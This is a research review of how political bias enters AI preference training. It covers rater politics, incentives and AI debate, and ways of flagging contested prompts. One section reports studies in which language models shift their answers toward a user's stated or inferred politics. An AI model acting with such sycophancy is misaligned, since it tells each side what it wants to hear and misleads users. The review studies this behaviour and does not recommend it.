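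Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models on both bases, with identical data and settings. The difference in values shrank early in training, then levelled off. It took roughly 100,000 preference pairs to largely remove the difference, and even that many didn't close the gap between either model and a third, Qwen. The experiment shows that pretraining can have a lasting effect on a reward model, but these values aren't left or right, so it doesn't show that pretraining causes the political lean. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, provide more direct but weaker evidence. They found a strong correlation between the political positions in training data and those of the resulting models, and in most cases the correlation was present before post-training, the stage that includes RLHF.

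*It's the humans, not the data* (2026), by contrast, traces models' bias about international conflicts to post-training rather than pretraining. The two accounts may be compatible. A model might learn from its pretraining text that certain political views tend to appear alongside careful, factual prose. Training that rewards such prose could then reinforce those views too, even if no rater had a political preference. The lean would first appear in post-training but would originate in the pretraining text. This would explain the lean in the truth-trained models, though nobody has tested it directly.

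*User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues, 2026) varied the training text and used no preference labels. Copies of a language model were trained on political articles about the same 52,304 subjects, taken from either Wikipedia or Grokipedia, an encyclopedia whose political content leans further right. Simulated users then argued with the models about politics. The smaller of two models was 13.1 percentage points more likely to accept an argument from a left-leaning user than from a right-leaning one after training on Wikipedia, and 1.2 points less likely after training on Grokipedia. In the larger model, the difference was 8.6 points after Wikipedia and 0.1 after Grokipedia.

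Text alone can therefore remove a political lean, but this doesn't prove that text caused the lean, because a strong enough push in the opposite direction can cancel a lean from any source.

In *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, Hagendorff (2025) argues that models lean left because of the goals developers set for them. Developers want models to be harmless, which in practice means avoiding hate speech and exclusion, and honest, which means agreeing with the scientific consensus on issues such as climate change and vaccines. Hagendorff thinks both goals fit left-wing values better, and that developers' guidelines leave out values that conservatives emphasize, such as loyalty, authority and sanctity. If that is right, even a conservative rater who followed the guidelines would produce left-leaning labels.

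This is plausible for some topics, but "inevitable" is too strong. Avoiding harm doesn't settle the abortion debate, for example, because the two sides disagree about who is harmed. Hagendorff cites Fulay's truth-trained models as support for the honesty argument, but those models leaned further left on labor unions than on climate. Not every model leans left. In *PoliticsBench* (2026), seven of eight language models scored between 19 and 39 on a scale from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal), while xAI's Grok scored −8, which was not significantly different from zero. Hagendorff could reply that Grok is less well aligned, but the claim would then need a test of alignment that doesn't assume aligned models lean left.

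### Agreeing with whoever is asking

A pool of raters split evenly between the parties should teach a reward model little or no political lean on average. But when raters write their own prompts, the wording may reveal their politics. The reward model could then learn to fit both parties' ratings by favoring answers that agree with the person asking, which researchers call sycophancy.

Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, asked 13 language models to comment on 450 invented news events, each with evidence for both a left-wing and a right-wing view. Some prompts described the user's political type, some included the user's opinion, and some did both. Other language models rated each comment from −10 (left) to +10 (right).

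A political label alone moved all 13 models toward the view presumably associated with that label. Kimi K2.5 moved by as much as 9 points for right-leaning users. Most models also moved toward a stated opinion, but the ones that responded most to labels tended to respond least to opinions (a rank correlation of −0.76). Kimi moved away from users' stated opinions, so a test that used only opinions would have missed its sycophancy. Labels and opinions together had less effect than the sum of their separate effects.

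Users may find the shift hard to notice. When the prompt stated an opinion, the share of comments that treated one position as the only defensible one rose from 18% to 38%. When the prompt gave only a label, the comments still clearly shifted, but that share rose to just 30%. The size of these effects is uncertain because language models scored the comments, and in a check of 100 comments their scores correlated at only 0.63 with human judges' scores.

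*Framing the Narrative* (2026) also found that models adapt strongly to a user's politics and less to other personal characteristics. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) suggests that part of the left lean is itself sycophancy. Six models gave left-leaning answers by default but moved sharply right when the user was a conservative Republican, and these rightward shifts were eight times as large as the leftward ones. The models may respond as if anyone giving them a political questionnaire is a left-leaning researcher. But a model that starts on the left also has more room to move right, which could produce the same pattern.

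Sycophancy can't explain everything that Elbouanani and colleagues found. When they replayed real online debates with both opponents in the same conversation, the models sided with left-leaning debaters in 61% of eligible comparisons and with right-leaning ones in 33%. Sycophancy alone would not favor either side when both are present. In the study's simulated debates, left-leaning users also did better by 13.6 points when both sides defended the same position. But the two sides gave different reasons for that position, so the models may have been responding to the reasons rather than the person.

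None of these studies compared models before and after training on preference pairs, so they don't measure how much of the sycophancy comes from raters. They do show that a developer can't test for political slant using only prompts from anonymous users, because a model could appear balanced on average while giving each side the answer it wants.

### Can raters' politics pass through neutral prompts?

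Partisan raters affect the model through their labels on political prompts, and their labels on neutral prompts might matter too. If people on one side tend to prefer a certain tone or level of formality, a model could learn that style from their ratings of answers about cooking, and also adopt the political views that accompany that style in its pretraining text.

Researchers tested a version of this on PRISM's chatbot ratings by comparing countries instead of parties. They took conversations in which users had not been asked to discuss values or controversies, and selected about 600 preference pairs from raters in each of four countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile and Mexico. They trained a separate copy of a small language model on each country's pairs, then compared each copy's answers to international survey questions with those of people in each country.

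The models did not reliably pick up their raters' national opinions. The American and British models matched their own country slightly better than the others, and the Chilean and Mexican models matched theirs slightly worse, but all four differences could be due to chance. The models' writing styles also barely differed. A classifier could distinguish the American model's writing from the British model's with only 53% accuracy.

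This is weak evidence that transfer doesn't happen. The model had only half a billion parameters, the dataset had only 600 pairs, and each country contains people with many different political views. PRISM doesn't record raters' party, so the researchers couldn't run the more relevant comparison between Democrats and Republicans.

Training data with no explicit political content can still change a model's political answers. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, trained one model to prefer coastal sports teams and another to prefer Southern ones, expecting the first to become more liberal and the second more conservative. Both models' political answers moved well away from the original model's, but usually in similar ways and with no clear lean to the left or right. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025)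 found that training on ordinary tasks, such as summarizing text and answering questions, also shifted models' scores on that test. Fulay's models, which were trained for truthfulness, had likewise learned nothing explicitly political.

A developer who took special care only with political prompts would miss changes like these. To catch them, the developer would need to test the model's political answers after every round of training, including rounds in which no prompt mentions politics.

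## Can payment, better presentation or AI debate make raters more accurate on contested facts?

Payment, clearer data and AI debate can make people more accurate, usually modestly, but there is less evidence that they reduce partisan bias. In most tests, bonuses for correct answers removed about a third of the bias or less. A clearer display of data helped people as much on a neutral question as on a political one. AI debate raised accuracy on disputed claims about COVID-19, but the experiment could not measure bias. In all these studies, people judged headlines, data or single claims instead of choosing between two chatbot answers, so the gains for raters could be larger or smaller.

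### Paying for correct answers

Rathje, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information*, showed Americans 16 political headlines. Four true and four false headlines appealed to Democrats, and the same number of each appealed to Republicans. Some participants could earn 50 cents for 13 correct answers or a dollar for 15.

In the first of four experiments, the bonus raised the average score from 10.4 correct answers to 11.0. Partisan bias, measured as the number of headlines a person believed that favored their own side minus the number that favored the other side, fell by 31%. The improvement came mainly from greater belief in true headlines that favored the other side. Participants believed 38% of these without a bonus and 52% with one. The bonus had no significant effect on belief in false headlines.

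In *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives*, Stein, Keuschnigg and van de Rijt (2024) used claims that participants had probably never seen. They wrote tweet-length summaries of 20 politically charged findings from academic journals and altered half of them to contradict the research. Across three studies, 1,344 liberals and conservatives judged whether the claims were true. In the first study, some participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each mistake. The second study raised both amounts to $1.50.

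The table shows how often participants were right when the truth suited their politics and when it didn't. The truth suits someone's politics when a claim that fits their views is true or a claim that goes against their views is false. We calculated these figures from the paper's percentages.

| Payment | Truth suits them | Truth doesn't suit them | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, flat fee | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
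| Study 1, 10 cents per answer | 70% | 52% | 18 points |
| Study 2, flat fee | 72% | 41% | 31 points |
| Study 2, $1.50 per answer | 71% | 47% | 24 points |

Payment raised accuracy only on claims where the truth was unwelcome to participants. Even with $1.50 at stake on every answer, they got fewer than half of those claims right, so a majority vote among people from one side would still tend to be wrong. The gaps are also much wider than the 9.3 points in the largest table-reading experiment. One likely reason is that the table-reading participants had the evidence in front of them, while Stein's could rely only on their own beliefs.

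### Do partisans know better?

The two teams draw different conclusions from similar results. Rathje's team emphasizes that a small bonus removed about 30% of the bias, while Stein's team emphasizes that 66% to 78% of it remained in the first two studies.

Someone who gives a false answer may believe it or may be misreporting what they believe. For example, people may call a flattering claim about their party true to support their side, even though they know it is false. Political scientists call this cheerleading. A bonus for correct answers gives these people a reason to stop, but it gives no such reason to people who believe the claim, because they expect to be paid for calling it true. Both sets of results are consistent with some partisan answers being insincere or careless and most of the rest being sincere.

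Cheerleading accounts for only some of the partisan bias that payment removes. A bonus can also make people think harder, and Rathje and colleagues found that participants spent slightly longer on each headline when they could earn one. Participants might also have guessed what fact-checkers believed and answered accordingly. To test this, the researchers replaced the money with a short text about the value of accuracy and a promise of feedback. Belief in true headlines that went against participants' politics rose from 35% to 44%, compared with 49% for the bonus, so guessing probably doesn't explain the whole effect. But the text did not significantly reduce overall bias.

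Stein and colleagues also considered whether people were unsure and used their politics as a tiebreaker. In their third study, participants neither gained nor lost money by calling a claim false. Under one of three payment schemes, they earned 50 cents for calling a true claim true and lost $1.50 for calling a false claim true, so it paid to call a claim true only if they were more than 75% sure of it. If the bias came mostly from guessing, most of it should have disappeared, because unsure partisans would have stopped endorsing claims that suited their politics. Instead, it fell by 39% on true claims and 44% on false ones. These reductions were larger than under the other two schemes, so tiebreaking may explain some of the bias, but many participants seem to have been confident and wrong.

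Stein's team argues that payment does less for unfamiliar claims because people have no better answer to give. This is plausible, but the comparison with Rathje's experiments doesn't support it. Rathje's headlines had already circulated and been fact-checked, yet the bonus removed about the same share of the bias as in Stein's study. A proper test would offer the same bonus for both old and new claims, which neither team did.

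Larger bonuses don't seem to be the solution either. The bonus was 15 times as large in Stein's second study as in the first, but bias fell by 22% instead of 34%, although the second study also recruited from a different website. Lack of information may be a bigger problem than lack of motivation. In *The motivation and consequence of fact-checking behavior*, people judged news items with 56% accuracy. Paying them for correct answers made no significant difference, but accuracy was 18.5% higher when they could check facts.

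A developer can pay for accuracy only where it already knows the answer. It could hide some claims with known answers among the ordinary prompts and pay raters based on their accuracy on those claims. None of these experiments tested whether the extra care would carry over to the other prompts.

Paying raters for agreeing with each other would be easier than paying them for accuracy, but it could make them less accurate. In one of Rathje's experiments, participants averaged about 11.0 correct answers when they had a bonus for accuracy alone, and 10.4 when they also had a bonus for predicting which headlines their own party would like.

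### Making the data easier to read

If raters misread evidence because the arithmetic is hard, a better display should help. In *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, Yu and Opfer (2024) gave 1,000 American adults the skin-cream or handgun problem, either as the usual table or as two number lines. Each line represented one group, such as cities that had banned concealed handguns. Green marked the share of the group where crime fell, and red marked the share where it rose. Because the lines were equally long, participants could compare the shares by eye instead of working out percentages.

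Participants were right 56% of the time with the lines and 43% with the table. The paper's abstract describes this as 75% greater accuracy, but that figure is the increase in the odds of a correct answer. Accuracy rose by about 30% in relative terms, and 56% is still not far above the 50% expected from a coin toss.

The lines helped about equally on the cream problem and the handgun-ban problem. Yu and Opfer had predicted a larger benefit on the handgun problem, which would have suggested that the lines reduced bias. But the experiment was a weak test of that prediction because prior opinions caused little average bias for the lines to remove. On the handgun problem, participants were right 50% of the time when the data matched their earlier opinion and 52% of the time when it didn't.

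The cream problem wasn't entirely neutral, because more than half of the participants leaned toward expecting a new cream to make rashes worse. In an unplanned analysis, numeracy helped people more on both problems when the data supported their earlier opinion. The pattern did not appear when the researchers used political identity instead of earlier opinions. This adds to the evidence that prior beliefs explain some of what looks like protection of a political identity.

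An aid can be valuable even if it doesn't reduce bias. A panel of 101 raters who are each right 45% of the time on unwelcome truths will usually choose the wrong answer by majority vote. If a better display raised each rater's accuracy to 58%, the majority would be right about 95% of the time, provided their errors were otherwise independent. The reward model would still learn a slant because the raters' bias would remain.

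Few chatbot answers contain a table like this one, so developers could rarely use number lines directly. But some errors on contested facts are ordinary comprehension errors, which developers can reduce without knowing a rater's politics.

### Two AI debaters against one AI adviser

In AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. Researchers proposed it in 2018 as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. They hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than telling a convincing one.

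In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested AI debate on 121 claims about COVID-19, such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. Experts had checked the claims against scientific papers. The researchers chose 68 judges from 650 Americans. Half held mainstream views about COVID-19, and half were skeptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks didn't work.

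In each session, a judge called a claim true or false, read and asked questions during three rounds of argument, and then judged the claim again. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the arguments and could cite both reliable sources and misinformation. In the debates, two copies of the model took opposite sides. In the comparison sessions, a single copy acted as an adviser and argued for the side the researchers assigned, which was wrong about half the time. There were 448 sessions of each kind.

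| Judges | Debate: before | Debate: after | One adviser: before | One adviser: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Skeptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

The paper reports that final accuracy was higher after a debate than after hearing from one adviser, by 15.2 points among mainstream judges and 4.7 among skeptics. Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points in both groups. The gaps differ because the single adviser made mainstream judges less accurate and skeptics more accurate. The gap among skeptics was not statistically significant (p = 0.2).

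Debate also improved the match between judges' confidence and their accuracy. The researchers measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between stated confidence and the result. Lower is better, and someone who always claimed to be 50% sure would score 0.25. The judges' score improved from 0.272 to 0.231 with debate and worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 with one adviser.

### When would a single adviser be better?

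The comparison favored debate because the adviser was wrong so often. We calculate from the paper's detailed results that judges' accuracy rose from 62% to 84% when the adviser argued for the truth, and fell from 61% to 37% when it argued for the falsehood. If judges responded the same way to a more reliable adviser, they would be more accurate than with debate as long as the adviser was right more than about 70% of the time.

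A developer may not know how reliable its AI adviser is on contested claims, so it helps that debate doesn't depend on a single model being right. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) shows that the risk of relying on one adviser extends to political news. In the study, 705 Americans checked headlines with chatbots that drew on either left-leaning or right-leaning outlets. Correct checks moved people's trust in the right direction even when the chatbot's politics opposed theirs, but wrong and inconclusive checks also changed how much people trusted the news. An AI adviser can therefore reduce partisan errors but also introduce a new error that raters from both parties share.

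### How much of the gain came from debate?

Rahman and colleagues did not assign judges to the two methods at random. All 68 worked with the single adviser first, and the researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, favoring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more practiced and perhaps more open to good arguments. Judges were about equally accurate at the start of both sets of sessions, so those chosen probably didn't know much more about COVID-19, but they may have learned more from what they read. These differences weaken the comparison with the adviser more than they weaken the evidence from the rise from 63.2% to 70.1%, which compares judgments before and after the same debates.

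The experiment also can't show whether debate reduces partisan bias. In the debate sessions, skeptics began almost as accurate as mainstream judges (62.0% and 64.2%), so there was almost no gap to close. Judges' general opinions about the pandemic may have helped little with such specific claims. A person who trusts masks, for example, might wrongly reject the true claim that cloth ones work less well. A test of bias would have had to separate the claims whose correct answer fit each judge's views from the rest. The experiment also had no neutral topic, so we can't tell whether debate helps more or less when a subject is contested.

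*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) provides a rough comparison. The study tested people on little-known scientific and technical developments, such as mirror life, that have no obvious party line. About half of the participants in each condition started with a false general belief about their topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser left it about the same (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

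The 16-point gain is more than twice the gain in the COVID-19 experiment, but that doesn't show that debate works better on neutral topics. Carro's participants started much lower, so they had more room to improve, and their debaters were copies of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. Each participant also judged only one debate. In both experiments, hearing two sides helped, while hearing one side that was often wrong didn't, and this similarity is more informative than the difference in gains.

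### Can AI judges replace the human ones?

Rahman and colleagues repeated the debates with AI judges. GPT-4o judged 69.8% of the claims correctly, about the same as the human judges. Its accuracy rose when the researchers gave it personas that combined the human judges' age, politics, education and COVID-19 beliefs. With personas, it judged 78.5% correctly if the debaters knew the persona and 77.3% if they didn't.

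Giving the model personas with human beliefs, half of them skeptical, oddly made it more accurate, and the experiment doesn't explain why. The personas didn't bring its verdicts closer to those of the people it was imitating. It agreed with the human judge 66.1% of the time with a persona and 67.9% without one. Two judges with accuracies of 70.1% and 78.5% would agree on about 61% of claims even if their errors were unrelated.

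Carro and colleagues had less success with personas in 2026. They instructed GPT-4o to hold a true belief about the topic in half of the cases and a false one in the other half, and debate raised its accuracy from 54% to 61%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy hardly changed overall, but when it was assigned a false belief, its accuracy fell from 13% to 8% after debate. Without assigned beliefs, its accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, which could be due to chance.

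The assigned beliefs probably bore less directly on the answers in Rahman's experiment than in Carro's. Rahman's personas had opinions on broad questions, such as whether masks give real protection, which often didn't settle the specific claim. The beliefs Carro assigned pointed to one of the two answers. An AI judge with a mild persona may therefore still use what it learned in training, while one with a strong false belief may just defend it. The 78.5% figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of AI judges' accuracy on contested facts in general.

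### Why value questions remain open

A developer can pay raters a bonus for accuracy only if there is an answer key, and value questions, such as whether the death penalty is just, don't have one. If the developer paid raters for matching its own view, they would learn to report that view. A clear chart can show whether murders rose after some states abolished executions, but two people who read it correctly may still disagree about the death penalty.

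Debates can be held on questions with no known correct answer, but then we can't tell whether they improved the judge's decision. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, ran debates on 145 moral dilemmas and questions of opinion. They first asked four language models each question several times and in different words. If a model's answer stayed the same, they treated it as the model's belief. Another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged the debates. All four debaters were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed, yet a separate AI evaluator rated their arguments against their beliefs as clearer and more relevant.

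On a factual question, this advantage would favor the correct answer if the models' beliefs were correct, but on a value question it would favor whichever side matched the models' existing views, and many models lean left. Debaters may also win more often when defending their beliefs partly because the judge already agrees with them, if both picked up similar moral views in training.

The judge's own views seemed to matter a great deal. When the same question was repeated with different debaters and the arguments in a different order, the judge chose the same side about 85% of the time. If human raters were as hard to persuade, debate would leave most labels on value questions unchanged. If they were easier to persuade, the labels could depend on which model argued better. OpenAI's o3 won more than 70% of its debates against the other three models, even though each debater argued both sides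 of every question.

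## How can a training pipeline recognise contested prompts, and who should judge them?

A pipeline can flag a prompt because of its topic, because raters disagree about the answers, or because their disagreement follows party lines. Disagreement along party lines is the most direct evidence of political division, but detecting it takes more raters per prompt than most preference datasets have. A developer would probably have to rely on a topic classifier for most prompts and measure partisan disagreement on a sample. There is less evidence about who should judge the flagged prompts. Routers that divide the judging between people and AI models have produced better reward models overall, but the published results don't show whether treating political prompts separately helps.

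### Two prompts with the same split

Suppose 10 Democrats and 10 Republicans each choose between answers A and B to two prompts.

| Prompt | Democrats who prefer A | Republicans who prefer A | Everyone who prefers A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a birthday toast | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 10 of 20 |
| Should the state ban handguns? | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 10 of 20 |

A common measure of spread is entropy. With two possible labels, it is 0 bits when everyone agrees and 1 bit when raters split evenly:

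entropy = −(p × log₂ p + (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p))

Here p is the share of raters who prefer A. Both prompts have an entropy of 1 bit, so this measure can't tell them apart. To find out how much of the disagreement party explains, we can subtract the entropy that remains within each party:

information from party = entropy of all labels − average entropy within the parties

Each party is evenly split on the toast, so party explains 1 − 1 = 0 bits. On the handgun ban, a 90:10 split within a party has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, so party explains about 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. Statisticians call this quantity mutual information.

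The two prompts need different treatment because the verdict on handguns depends on which party has more raters, while the verdict on the toast is the same whatever the raters' party.

A party gap doesn't show which party is right. On a factual question, it may mean that one party is mostly wrong. The gap depends on the answers as well as the prompt. If two answers about handguns take the same position and differ only in length, raters from the two parties may not disagree about which is better.

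| Method | What it requires | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Topic list or classifier | The prompt | New disputes, and whether the answers differ politically |
| Spread of labels | Several raters per pair | Whether politics caused the disagreement |
| Gap between groups | Many raters per pair, and their politics | Divisions the developer didn't record, and errors both sides share |

### What a topic list can and can't catch

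A pipeline can use a list of topics to recognise contested prompts before anyone has rated them. For *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) started with Wikipedia's list of controversial issues, which has about a thousand entries. They used a language model to select topics that were politically or socially controversial and had a clear left and right side in US or Western politics. They then turned the roughly 500 remaining topics into training prompts.

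Such a classifier can also examine real prompts, but the share it flags depends on the definition of "political". For *IssueBench* (2025), a collection of prompts for testing political bias, two people read 1,000 real user prompts and looked for any matter of public debate or collective decision-making. They labelled 7.5% as political and another 8% as borderline. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) used a language model to classify 42,300 US chatbot conversations and flagged 3.5%, counting only those that substantially involved subjects such as elections, legislation or public policy. The two studies also used different prompts, so the stricter definition may explain only part of the difference.

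*IssueBench*'s two annotators disagreed on only 36 of the 1,000 prompts, but most of the prompts were plainly not political. Thirty-six is a substantial number compared with the 155 that ended up as political or borderline.

Lists also go out of date. Someone compiling a list in 2018 would have had no reason to include face masks. Wikipedia's list covers subjects that editors have fought over persistently, so a new dispute will usually be missing at first. A classifier can generalize to subjects that aren't on any list, but it may miss those that became political after its training data ended.

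A list made for one country may not suit another. Phan's team removed regional conflicts that had no clear American left and right, and noted that their topics would need adapting for use elsewhere. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek on 646 topics from an archive of articles that Chinese authorities had censored. Those topics may not be the ones that divide people in China, because a government can censor a story that most citizens agree about.

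Controversial subjects aren't always political. *Identifying Constructive Conflict in Online Discussions through Controversial yet Toxicity Resilient Posts* (2025) describes a classifier trained on Wikipedia topics. "Feminism" counts as controversial, "Snow leopard" doesn't, and the 1956 Winter Olympics and Michael Jackson's health fall in between. The classifier also gave different scores to posts on the same topic, depending on their wording.

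The biggest problem with sorting prompts by topic is that one topic can include questions of both fact and value. "How many people did the United States deport last year?" and "Should it deport more?" are both about immigration. If the developer sends every immigration prompt to a balanced panel, the panel will vote on a number it could look up. Sending them all to migration experts instead would let the experts' values decide whether deportation is right.

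A classifier therefore needs to identify more than the topic. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), a study of politicians' social media posts, used a language model to label each post's broad topic, its specific issue, any stance and its target, and whether the post was likely to cause disagreement. A training pipeline would also need to record whether the prompt has a checkable answer.

Even that won't settle every case, because one answer can mix the two. "The minimum wage should rise, since past increases cost few jobs" contains a claim about jobs and a recommendation. Coyne recommends splitting the rating task into dimensions, each with suitable raters. An economist could check the claim about jobs, while a panel judged whether the answer treated both sides fairly.

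### How many raters does a party gap require?

With only a few raters, a chance split can easily look partisan. If two Democrats and two Republicans split 2:2 for reasons unrelated to party, the split will fall exactly along party lines a third of the time. With 10 raters from each party and a 10:10 split, chance would produce a gap as wide as the one on handguns only about once in 900 cases.

Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, reached a similar number with a different method. They measured how far labels cluster around two separate peaks, and compared the clustering within a real group, such as women, with that within random groups of the same size. Their estimates became reasonably reliable by 20 annotators per comment, but many datasets have only three to five. Because the method pools evidence across a dataset, a developer could use it to learn that raters'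 party affects some of the labels, but not to identify which prompts are responsible.

They also warn against combining labels from different items before comparing groups. On one handgun prompt, answer A may support a ban, and on the next it may oppose one. Democrats would prefer A the first time and B the second, so adding up the votes for A would cancel out the gaps between groups. The developer should measure the gap on each pair of answers first and then average the gaps.

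Using a classifier to choose which prompts get many ratings would cost less than collecting many ratings for every prompt. InstructGPT's reward model used about 33,000 prompts, so collecting 20 ratings for each would take 660,000 labels. If a classifier first picked out the 7.5% that are political, those prompts would need about 50,000. It makes sense to set the classifier to flag too much rather than too little, because a prompt flagged by mistake would only waste money, while a missed one would go to ordinary raters with no check on their politics.

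A developer could also find opposing camps without asking raters about their politics. Community Notes does this with a model that predicts each rating from four parts:

rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's position × note's position)

The last part is positive when the rater and the note are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. The program estimates all the positions from patterns in the ratings. This works only if raters judge many of the same items. The main division it finds may not be political.

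Any method based on disagreement also needs raters who are willing to disagree. In September 2022, the program began tying volunteers' privileges to whether their ratings matched its final verdicts. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,202 people who rated notes both before and after the change. The correlation between how closely a note's position matched a rater's own and how they rated the note fell from 0.79 to 0.53. Across all raters, the minority camp's share fell from 41.6% to 36.2%. The researchers conclude that people in the minority adjusted their ratings to fit the majority.

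Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in October 2022 might also have affected how people rated, so a before-and-after comparison can't prove that the new rule was responsible. But penalizing raters for disagreeing with the majority on contested prompts could shrink the party gap without anyone changing their mind, and that risk is a reason not to do it.

### Choosing between people and a model: HyPER

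In *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2025) built HyPER, a router that assigns each preference pair to either a person or a language model for labelling. Miranda (2024) describes how it works in a blog post about the project, *Hybrid preferences*.

1. The researchers collected labels from both people and GPT-4 for the preference pairs in MultiPref.
2. They made different mixes of the two, using human labels for some pairs and GPT-4's labels for the rest. They trained a reward model on each mix and scored it on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models.
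3. They described each mix by counting the kinds of pairs that had gone to people, such as those with long prompts or similar answers. They then fitted a formula that predicts the RewardBench score from these counts. The formula is quadratic, so it can represent a benefit that levels off or reverses as people label more pairs of one kind.
4. HyPER uses the formula to predict the scores of many new mixes without training a reward model on each, and picks the mix with the highest prediction.

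Reward models trained on the chosen mix of human and GPT-4 labels scored 7% to 13% higher on RewardBench than those trained on either kind alone. They were also 2% to 3% better when researchers used them to pick the best of several answers on other benchmarks. For MultiPref, a mix with about 37% human labels beat the fully human dataset.

Human labels helped most on prompts with moderate safety concerns, where the request might cause some discomfort, and on prompts with a moderate number of goals or constraints. Miranda suggests that simple prompts may not need a human rater and that very complex ones may be at least as hard for people as for models.

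Neither account of HyPER mentions political content among the features. The "safety concern" feature might capture some political prompts, since a prompt about abortion could make people uncomfortable, but a prompt about tax rates probably wouldn't.

Adding a political feature would be easy, but the router would also need a suitable test to learn from. HyPER learns which judge produces the best score on RewardBench. That approach could work for contested facts if the test included enough of them and the correct answers favoured each party half the time. For contested values, the router would learn only which judge shares the test writers' preferences.

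### Choosing between reward models

A pipeline can also train several reward models and choose among them. In *Reward Model Routing in Alignment* (ICLR 2026), Wu and Lu (2025) make this choice separately for each preference pair. As an example of why this might help, they note that the top reward model on one benchmark beat the runner-up on mathematics and safety but did worse on factual accuracy.

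Their router first uses existing preference data to learn which reward models tend to agree with the labels on which kinds of pairs. During training, it keeps an estimate of each model's usefulness and of how uncertain that estimate is. For every new pair, it draws a random value from each model's range of plausible estimates, uses the model with the highest draw, and updates that model's estimate from the result. A reward model whose usefulness is uncertain is therefore still used occasionally. The method beat any single reward model, as well as combinations of several, on tests of instruction-following and reasoning.

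Wu and Lu examine the two answers as well as the prompt. This would help on political topics, where the same prompt may produce a divisive pair of answers or a harmless one. But their router measures a reward model's reliability by its agreement with existing labels. If most of those labels came from Democrats, the router would tend to choose the reward model that agrees with Democrats on political pairs.

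### Experts for facts, panels for values

For a contested fact, the best human judge is someone who knows the subject and has time to check sources. Even experts disagree, though, and the professional fact-checkers in Allen's study agreed with one another less about political articles than about others. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a report on building a large preference dataset, found that annotators who used language models to check facts and look up background information matched trusted labels more often than annotators who didn't. The advantage was largest on tasks with an objective answer.

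Experts have no special authority on contested values, so a politically balanced panel is a better choice. Such a panel can also help with contested facts when no expert is available.

A panel of ten Democrats and ten Republicans is balanced but not representative, because it includes no independents. Coyne adds that even a representative panel doesn't suit every aim. A developer who wants to find the different ways an answer could hurt people needs a wide range of raters, including members of small groups that might barely appear in a representative panel.

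The aim also affects how to count the votes. Coyne thinks a simple majority may be enough on a matter of fact. To estimate community standards, the developer should keep the percentages, because the division of opinion is part of what it wants to know.

The panel's task also depends on which question it is given. Raters asked "Would most people find this offensive?" are reporting on public opinion, while raters asked "Should the system be able to produce this?" are making a decision. If a company says that the public decided but removes raters who disagree with its staff, it keeps control of the decision while appearing to pass on the responsibility.

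### Political errors of AI judges

AI judges are much cheaper than experts or panels, and they did about as well as people in one set of debates over COVID-19 claims. But they also make political errors, and several copies of one model tend to make the same ones.

One such error is reporting strong opinions as neutral. Kotte (2026), in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, had three small open models label 280 tweets about abortion as for, against or neutral. In the reference labels, 67.5% of the tweets were against. Zephyr labelled only 27.9% as against, and Mistral and Qwen each labelled 43.9% that way. All three used the neutral label too often, which Kotte calls neutrality bias.

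Changing the instructions didn't solve the problem. Letting the models reason before answering raised Mistral's figure to 53.9% but lowered Qwen's to 40.7%. Telling Mistral to be safe and fair lowered its figure to 37.1%.

Most of the tweets opposed abortion, so these totals don't show whether the models under-report strong opinions in general or only opposition to abortion. The models were also far smaller than today's leading ones, and Kotte limits the finding to this task. Still, an AI judge that labels one-sided answers as neutral could let a political slant into the training data.

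An AI judge can also get the total right while mislabelling many individual items. On a separate set of tweets, Zephyr labelled 43% as hate speech, which was exactly the right share. But it missed 32% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 24% of the others, and these errors happened to cancel out. A developer should therefore check an AI judge separately on answers that favor the left and answers that favor the right, even if its overall results look balanced.

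Using several AI judges may not help if they share a bias. *PoliticsBench* tested three judges on a left-leaning, a right-leaning and a balanced response, using a scale on which positive scores mean left. The average scores were 50, −62 and 15.5 respectively. The judges agreed closely with one another, so comparing them would not have shown that they scored the balanced response left of center. However, the test used only one response of each kind, and the "balanced" one may really have leaned left.

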